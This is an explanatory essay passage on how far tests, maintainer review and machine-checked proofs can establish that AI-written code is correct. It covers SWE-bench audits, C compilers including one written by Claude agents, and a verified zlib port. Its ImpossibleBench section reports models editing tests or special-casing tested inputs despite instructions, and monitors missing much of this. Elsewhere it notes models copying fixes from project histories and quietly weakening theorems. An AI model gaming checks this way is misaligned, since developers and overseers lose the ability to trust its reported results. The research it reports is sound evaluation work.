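Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023. Its 2,294 problems come from issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in a set that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' own fix. The others are regression tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix, so failing one means the patch has broken something else.

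Some of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that seemed sound. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on it when they released a model.

The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, which they could also read, not to specify what every correct patch must do. Such tests can pass a bad patch or fail a good one when they are used to judge patches from outside the project, and auditors have found many examples of both.

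### Bad patches that passed

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the AI patches. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers read the code to see whether the original tests were too weak. They found 36 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and a smaller collection called SWE-bench Lite.

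One of those problems requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both the x and the y values have gaps. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and then stopped with an error if the lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only the x values had gaps.

Some mistakes came from the program that reads the test results. It was written to read one result per line, so when a result ran over two lines, it could read part of a comment as the name of a test. Together, the weak tests and these reading errors let through 345 wrong patches.

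In *SWE-ABS*, Boxi Yu and a different group (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 passing patches that the top 30 agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first had a language model write tests for lines of code that the change affected but no test ran. They then had a model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The 2025 study had found weak tests for 26 of the 500 problems, while this one strengthened the tests for half of the 500, so the earlier count mostly reflected how thoroughly people had searched.

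Most errors in the wrong patches were faulty logic or incomplete fixes rather than careless slips. Conference slides for the study, *SWE-ABS* (2026), class 46% of the errors as faulty logic and 29% as incomplete fixes, in which the agent repaired the main case but missed related ones.

In one problem, developers of the web framework Django wanted to hand a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. Their fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number, and those patches fail it.

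Whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password. The developers' fix suggests it should, but a programmer who expected only text could reasonably disagree. Yu and colleagues used the developers' fixes as their guide to correct behaviour, and had three language models vote on whether each deliberately altered patch was wrong. They also rewrote tests that rejected acceptable alternatives. The figure of one in five still depends partly on judgements about what the software was supposed to do.

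### Good patches that failed

OpenAI was more worried about the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. It audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the developers' own solution. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to show the types that programmers have declared in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't described in the issue. One set of tests came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the agent was told about only one.

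These percentages amount to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the developers' fix or the exact wording of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so they had seen this material in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not spell out, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

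The next day, a forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected. Its writer had audited 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature in question. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supplied an email address every time. Another task had a test that was wrong. It required the program to answer "false" when asked whether 3 is absent from the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct program would fail.

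OpenAI later reported its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the agents to say that a task's tests checked too little, so even people and AI systems assigned to examine the tests disagreed about which were adequate.

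By then, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound tasks can score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It could have passed them without cheating, because some tests were too lenient and a model can sometimes guess a detail that the task leaves out. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

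A similar mismatch affected about 38 of OpenAI's October mathematics papers, whose Lean code did not state the main theorem. Those mismatches were easier to find because people could read the formal statement directly. In SWE-bench, a set of tests defines what counts as correct, and auditors had to reconstruct that definition from examples.

### Ten thousand wrong candidates

Suppose a wrong program has a 0.001 chance of passing a test suite and a right program always passes. If a developer gets programs right nine times in ten, each program has a 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 chance of being wrong and passing, and a 0.9 chance of being right and passing. Only about one in 9,000 passing programs will be wrong, so the developer can reasonably trust the suite.

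If an AI system working on a harder problem produces 10,000 wrong candidates and one right one, about 10 of the wrong ones pass (10,000 × 0.001), along with the right one. If the system submits one of these at random, that program will be wrong about ten times in eleven. The test suite is as good as before, but there are now thousands of wrong programs for the one right one.

A proof checker doesn't have this weakness. If each of the 10,000 wrong candidates came with an attempted proof that it met its specification, a sound checker would reject them all, as it would ten million. Keles, who has written about both testing and verification, points out that developers can therefore let an AI system search for a proof for days or weeks. This holds only if the checker is sound, and a long enough search might find another bug like those in Lean's kernel.

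The 3/n rule for turning passed tests into a failure rate is also unreliable when a developer uses the tests to choose among many candidates, because it assumes that the test results did not influence the choice. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs that each fail on 0.2% of inputs, with unrelated faults. Each has about a 0.25% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 91%. A developer who keeps a program that passed and applies the rule will report 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.1% of inputs, when the true rate is 0.2%.

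If the 1,000 candidates are fixed in advance, running 9,900 random tests instead of 3,000 restores the 95% confidence. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so having many candidates is manageable. But if the agent sees which tests failed and revises its program, later candidates depend on the tests and the calculation no longer holds. The developer then needs a fresh set of random tests for the final program, and another if it fails and the agent revises it again. Few projects have even one set of random tests that represents real use.

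The candidates' faults are also likely to be related. All 25 Django patches left out the same conversion. If AI models tend to make a mistake that the test suite doesn't catch, the chance that a wrong program passes may be far above 0.001, and running more agents won't help.

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that a sufficiently determined system can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, whereas "A proof cannot be gamed." This is true of the proof itself, but a system that searches for the easiest program to prove correct may well exploit a gap in the specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that passes every test but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for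 others, which lets an attacker work out the key. A proof would catch this only if the specification covered timing.

Much software can't yet be proved correct because, as Keles observes, most programs don't have even an informal specification. Keles also observes that some properties are easier to measure than to prove. Proving that one program runs faster than another on a particular processor would require a mathematical model of that processor, while anyone who has the machine can time both programs.

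### Fitting the code to the tests

An agent that can read the tests can pass them without many attempts by writing a program that only gives the expected answers. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models do this. They altered the tests for tasks from existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to contradict the instructions. For instance, if the task was to recognise prime numbers, a test might require the program to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to work around it. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the model had disobeyed.

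GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered to include one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of similarly altered short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. These were the leading models of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models pass tests in these ways.

The comparisons between conditions are probably more durable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks because they had lost useful information. Letting an agent see its failures and try again raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on one altered version from 33% to 38%. Letting models end a task by asking for a person to look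 at it worked better for some of them. GPT-5's cheating rate on that altered version fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so this sort of cheating can't explain most SWE-bench scores. In everyday work, the tests usually sit in the same folder as the code, and developers expect an agent to run them. A second AI model can look for cheating. In this study, such monitors caught 86–89% of it on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work.

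For formal proofs, comparator's trusted file is a simpler defence. The agent can safely read the theorem's statement there, because knowing what it has to prove doesn't help it prove something false.

### What maintainers turn down

A patch may pass sound, thorough tests and still be unwanted. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict these reviewers were.

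METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68% of them. METR used that rate as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved was scored at 50%. After this adjustment, the models' benchmark scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the share of their patches that maintainers would have merged.

The 68% approval rate also means that a second reviewer rejected almost a third of the changes that an earlier one had accepted. The maintainers still rated these human patches as 90% of the way to being ready on average, so they mostly disagreed about finishing touches. Some of the projects' standards may also have changed between the two reviews. Even so, a reviewer's decision to accept or reject a patch is uncertain evidence of whether it works.

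The maintainers rejected AI patches mainly because they didn't fix the problem, fixed it but broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models' failures tended to be more concentrated in the last group. Claude Opus 4, for example, passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches had poor style, whereas the older model's had more often failed the tests.

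METR doesn't present this as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch in response to reviewers' comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious or led them to miss faults.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited, because it picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are much more common among those. As models improve, unfair tests will cause a larger share of their remaining failures, so a benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum.

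In June 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark meant to measure what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks developed with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A solution has to pass hidden tests, but it can still score zero if it changes code it should have left alone or breaks a rule that the maintainer considers essential. The agent also has to write its own tests. The graders run these on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't be testing for the problem.

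One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is currently the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer treats this as a reason to reject the patch. Mathlib's reviewers make similar judgements about proofs that Lean has already accepted.

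Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 13.4% on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and Cognition chose difficult ones for FrontierCode, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the difference between passing tests and being fit to merge. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents. The scores date from June. Cognition has since revised FrontierCode, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that one revision gives zero to agents that look up the solution online. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its November models are better at coding and helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have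 been infeasible.

### Matching the check to the harm

Developers scrutinize some changes more than others. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics at a conference in Germany in July 2026. The participants agreed that their trust in AI work depended on how uncertain a decision was and how hard it would be to reverse. One would accept something without fully understanding it if a failure could do only limited damage. Another became more nervous the closer a change came to a database with 10 million users.

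This was a small group of volunteers describing their own habits, and people may check less than they say. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said of some of his AI-written code, "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff is the list of lines a patch changes). But Karpathy also described working much more cautiously on code he cares about, which fits what the group said.

The group also thought that the existing tests and automatic checks were still the right ones. One participant said that AI-written code deserved "the same level of distrust" as human code. That is sensible for a single change by an agent that was trying to solve the problem, but less sensible when the agent has tried hundreds of versions against the same tests. A pass is then weaker evidence than when a person wrote one version and ran the tests once.

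Some developers reply that they don't need to catch every error before release. They can release a new version to a small share of users, watch for failures, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a new version fails on one in 1,000. Releasing it to everybody would cause about 1,000 failures a day. Sending it a random 1% of requests would cause about 10, which may be enough for engineers to notice the problem and withdraw the new version.

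A staged release also provides evidence that SWE-bench's tests can't, because its requests are a random sample of real use. If 10,000 requests all succeed and failures are independent, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which is good enough for many services. Nothing similar works for a theorem, because a statement about all whole numbers is false if it fails for even one of them.

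The reply depends on somebody noticing the failure. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of code review. An affected server could leak private data while appearing to work normally, so counting errors would not have revealed the flaw. The overflow in Java's binary search would have passed a staged release too, since hardly anyone had a list of a billion items. SQLite, a database that runs on most phones, has millions of tests, but Keles notes that researchers still find bugs in it.

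Restoring the old version also repairs only the program, and can't make a leaked password secret again or undo a wrong dose from a medical device. For a shopping site's recommendations, a good test suite and a quick way to restore the old version may be enough, even if an AI agent tried 10,000 versions. An encryption library needs much stronger evidence before its release, because an attacker needs only one input that the tests missed.

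## C compilers: tested, proved and written by AI

A fault in a compiler can break any program the compiler translates, even one that people have carefully tested or proved correct. Compilers for C, the language of most operating systems, allow an unusually direct comparison of methods because researchers have tested them with millions of random programs, proved most of one correct, and had a team of AI agents write another from scratch.

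### One sentence for every program

A C compiler turns a program written in C into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Its main requirement is that the machine code does what the C program specifies. This one requirement covers every C program, whereas a specification for a payroll system needs thousands of separate rules.

It relies on a definition of what each program should do. The C standard, a long document in English, provides one, but not for every case. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard, for which a compiler may do anything. One is adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. They also count 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's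 arguments. Two correct compilers can therefore produce different results from a program that contains either kind.

### Random programs and a vote

Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and used it for differential testing. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Every Csmith program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. If two compiled versions of a program print different checksums, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority result usually shows which. The method works without anyone knowing the correct output in advance.

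Different results from two compilers prove that at least one has a bug only if the program has a single meaning, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from ensuring this. As it builds a program, it tracks which variables each piece of code might read or change, and discards any piece that could cause undefined behaviour. It also adds checks that stop arithmetic from overflowing.

In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until the bugs are fixed.

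GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite, the share of GCC's own lines that the tests ran rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The random programs mostly ran the same lines as the old tests but in new combinations, which matters because a suite can run a faulty line many times without exposing the fault.

Many of the bugs were in optimisers, the parts of a compiler that rewrite a program to make it faster. For example, an optimiser may shorten "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" if a is less than b, because the second condition then covers the first. LLVM wrongly shortened "x = 0 or x < −3" to "x < −3", which is false at x = 0, where the original is true. It had compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293, so 0 counted as the smaller.

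### Where CompCert still went wrong

Anyone who tried to prove that optimisation correct would have had to show that a was less than b, and the proof would have failed. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others developed in France, has a machine-checked proof in Rocq for its optimisations and most of its other stages. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state the theorem that if CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the resulting assembly code (a readable form of machine code) has the same observable behaviour as the source.

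Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. They found six bugs in its front end, the part that reads the source program, which had no proof at the time. These bugs made CompCert produce wrong code, and one made it treat −1 as greater than 1. They also found that the proof's description of a processor left out a limit on the size of numbers in an instruction, just as the proof of binary search left out the limit on whole numbers. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, although the 16 bits available could hold nothing below −32,768. No wrong program resulted, because the assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction.

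Csmith's developers found no bugs in CompCert's optimiser, although 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC were in its optimiser. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. Leroy had by then extended CompCert's proof to some of the front end, partly because of their bug reports.

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the faults found in CompCert and two variants of it. None were in the proved parts. Two were in the front end, and most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands the abstract instructions used in the proof into real ones and prints them as text. In one variant, this code printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. Compilers rarely need "nand", so nobody noticed the mistake until somebody compiled randomly generated programs. Another fault,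 in copying blocks of memory, led to wrong code on four kinds of processor without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé blame ordinary causes, such as tedious code that nobody had tested systematically.

Other mistakes were in the formal descriptions of processors. CompCert's proof relies on lists of the registers (a processor's small, fast storage slots) that each abstract instruction overwrites, and several of these lists were incomplete. None of the omissions seems to have produced wrong code. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation, proved it correct using the incomplete lists, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong programs.

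The theorem also does not cover programs that CompCert fails to compile, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The handful of crashes that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert did not contradict the proof. People know that CompCert can compile real software because they have used it for that.

Two proofs may also rest on incompatible assumptions. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of seL4, as saying that seL4 does not rely on CompCert because he cannot be certain that CompCert's assumptions about the meaning of C match those in seL4's proofs. He prefers to compile the code with GCC and then check that particular output against the source.

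Even so, according to its website, CompCert was qualified in March 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners, the first time that developers could count their choice of compiler towards certifying critical flight software.

### Sixteen agents and GCC

The compiler that AI agents wrote has no proof of correctness. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes the experiment. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions and without internet access, and used just under $20,000 of computing. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers wrote to be especially hard.

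Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because agents working unsupervised will solve the wrong problem if the tests are flawed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) illustrates the need for tests with a rough calculation. The compiler has 351 source files. If each had an independent 99% chance of being right at the first attempt, the chance that all were right would be 2.9%.

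At first, each agent could work on a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up, because it either worked or didn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. One standard version of the kernel has 2,844 C files, so repeated halving would find a single bad file in at most 12 rounds. Some faults needed a further search because they appeared only when Claude's compiler had handled a particular pair of files.

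Carlini listed what still didn't work. The compiler used GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on x86 processors, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker (the linker joins separately compiled files into one program) still had bugs. It couldn't build some projects. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and new features often broke old ones. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so this list from early 2026 doesn't show what AI can do now.

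### What other people's tests found

In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a comparison from the same week, the result depended on what was measured. Claude's compiler handled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini had used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration. Claude's compiler also built a version of SQLite that answered every query in a benchmark correctly. That version and GCC's unoptimised one would both have passed a test that checked only the answers, but Claude's took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run the benchmark, while GCC's took about 10 seconds.

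Derek Jones, a compiler writer who writes the blog Shape of Code, found that Claude's compiler handled many obscure features of C but accepted some invalid programs, such as one that declared two variables with the same name in the same scope. He suspects this is because nearly all the code Claude learned from was valid. Compiling SQLite or Linux cannot reveal this fault because their code is valid too, and neither can testing with Csmith, which generates only valid programs. Jones also found that the compiler contained code for an optimisation that removes repeated calculations, but the repetitions remained in the compiled output of the few programs he tried.

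*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article by Chips and Cheese with genuine measurements, found that eight standard benchmark programs lost more than 70% of their speed on average. One program crashed every time on an Arm processor but sometimes finished on Intel and AMD processors.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran the most informative test. Someone had already reported that Claude's compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar tool that works out each program's correct output itself. Regehr (2026) ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more wrong code, and neither did a second run of about 200,000 Csmith programs.

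The second run is the better evidence, because Codex had not used Csmith's programs to guide its repairs. By the 3/n rule, it gives 95% confidence that the repaired compiler mistranslates fewer than 0.0015% of the programs Csmith generates, compared with about 14% before the repairs. But people don't write programs the way Csmith does, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary code. Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain in features that the two tools don't cover.

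Regehr's result also qualifies de Moura's criticism that Claude's compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its tests and "will not generalize." Regehr agrees that the agents could easily have produced a compiler so specialised that nobody could repair it, but this one needed 11 fairly basic corrections to handle hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs.

### Dividing 3,357,492,005 by 3

One of Regehr's shortened programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, discards the remainder and prints the result, which should be 1,119,164,001. Claude's compiler translated the program incorrectly. Regehr doesn't say which of the 11 faults was responsible, but one of them could explain the error. The compiler had a fast method for dividing by a fixed number, which worked only for values up to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number, but it wrongly treated many larger unsigned values as safe for this method.

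A test suite could contain thousands of divisions and miss this fault if all the numbers were small. Claude's compiler had passed 99% of the tests in most suites, and had built SQLite and the Linux kernel, with the fault still in it. Anyone trying to prove the fast method correct would have had to show that every value it received was within the limit, which is not true of 3,357,492,005.

### How far a reference program can replace trust

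Regehr doesn't know Rust well and didn't try to understand the compiler or Codex's repairs. He still obtained strong evidence that the compiler worked on a large class of programs, regardless of who wrote it. The people who compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis were in a similar position. Like Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, the standard of correctness for C existed before the work, and the compiler's author didn't choose it. C already had a written standard, large test suites and two good compilers to compare against.

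The evidence for the compiler is weaker because it comes from a sample. More than a decade of random testing has not removed all the bugs from mature compilers. RISE, an industry project, continuously runs random programs from Csmith and YARPGen through GCC and still finds bugs that GCC's own tests miss. *GapForge* (2026), which targets parts of a compiler that other tests rarely reach, found eight crashes and four cases of wrong code in GCC and LLVM. AI makes this kind of search easier. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer working with Codex and Claude found 40 programs in three days that Nvidia's compiler ptxas mistranslates, though some of these failures probably share a cause.

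A reference program can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a Csmith program, and they suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. An AI-written compiler may be less independent, since models learn from the source code of existing compilers. Jones searched elsewhere for some of the comments in one such compiler and found no copies. But a model could still repeat a conceptual mistake from another compiler in new code, and a vote that included both compilers would count the same mistake twice.

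Most new software has no reference version to compare it with. The main exception is a rewrite of an existing program, where the old version can serve as the reference. For other programs, de Moura suggests creating a reference by first writing a slow version simple enough to be obviously correct. An AI system can then write a fast version and prove that the two always agree, which is stronger than comparing them on random inputs.

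Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. In the same paper, a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for another kind of language, describes having Claude write a 7,800-line proof for one of its stages in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The paper warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the statement. For a C compiler, much of that reading is already done, because CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of several processors have been public for years, and people have found and corrected mistakes in them.

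## Compression programs with machine-checked proofs

Like a C compiler, a lossless compressor has a main requirement that fits in one sentence. Decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. In early 2026 Claude proved this for a program that handles zlib, one of the most widely used compression formats. The proof is a fair test of whether ordinary software can be trusted as much as a theorem, because the proved statement is short enough to examine and someone has since tried hard to break the program.

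### The zlib conversion

The original zlib is a C library that many programs include. De Moura reports that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with very little guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the format, including DEFLATE, the compression method it uses, and this version passed the C library's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about the code. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

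The main theorem guarantees that if the program compresses any data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes), at any compression level, decompressing the result returns exactly the original. The number of possible files below that size has about 2.6 billion digits, so no test suite could establish the same thing. The size limit comes from a fixed allowance of steps that Claude used in the proof, not from the format, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

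### A compressor that does nothing

Suppose a compressor and its matching decompressor both return their input unchanged. Compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, so this useless pair satisfies the round-trip property, and the proof takes one line.

No lossless compressor can make every file shorter, so a specification can't require the output to always be shorter than the input. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to compress to the same result, and the decompressor could not recover both. Users want a program that shrinks the files they actually have, but nobody has a formal definition of those files, so people measure compression instead. For example, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) compares four compressors on 64 MiB of Lean source code.

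The round-trip property also doesn't specify the file format. People use zlib because other programs can read its output, and the property doesn't require that. To specify the format, someone has to define formally which byte sequences represent which data. The compressor's output must then represent its input, and the decompressor must return the right data for every valid file, whichever program wrote it. Claude's theorem covers only files that its own compressor produced.

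In *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, Senjak and Hofmann (2016) wrote such a definition for DEFLATE in Rocq (then called Coq). The official standard is in English and was unclear in places, so they had to settle what the format was before they could prove anything about it. They then proved that their compressor and decompressor reverse each other, which they believed nobody had done before. No proof could show that their definition matched the format other programs use, so for that they relied on trying their program with other implementations.

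Claude's conversion relied on the C library's tests for the same purpose. De Moura writes that passing them confirmed that the two programs behave the same way, which is too strong a claim for a finite set of tests. Still, a misreading of the format would probably corrupt many ordinary files, so tests are well suited to finding it. The proof covers cases that tests would miss, such as a rare combination of bytes that the program compresses but cannot decompress correctly.

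A decompressor can satisfy the round-trip property even if it takes a century to run or needs more memory than any computer has. Limits on time and memory have to be proved separately or measured.

### A hundred million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes looking for faults in the verified program by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs to make it fail. Gopinathan had Claude run the search, and removed the theorems and documentation so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified Lean code, but it found two faults in code that the proofs didn't cover.

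One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had proved any theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the recorded size against the size of the file.

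The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the result wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in Java's binary search, and it occurred in code that the proof assumed to be correct. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

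The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the round-trip theorem. The tools that Claude used mostly detect memory errors and crashes, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Both faults matter to someone who opens an archive from a stranger, even though the theorem is true.

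Other verified systems have failed in similar places. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, mostly where the proved code interacted with unproved code. The faults that testers found in CompCert were also outside its proved parts.

Formal work can contain mistakes. De Moura describes Veil, a tool from Ilya Sergey's group in Singapore for verifying the rules that networked computers use to reach agreement. While using it on a protocol called Rabia, the group found an inconsistency that two other tools had missed in an earlier formal verification.

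### Four facts about a decoding table

In July 2026 the programmer Adam Langley, who writes the blog ImperialViolet, built a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format that is replacing gzip. He didn't build a compressor, so he couldn't prove that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. He instead proved four facts about a table that the decompressor uses.

The decompressor is always in one of a fixed number of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol. It also determines how many bits the decompressor reads next and what number it adds to them to get the next state. In Langley's example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, the symbol B has five of them:

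| State for B | Bits to read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 to 11 |
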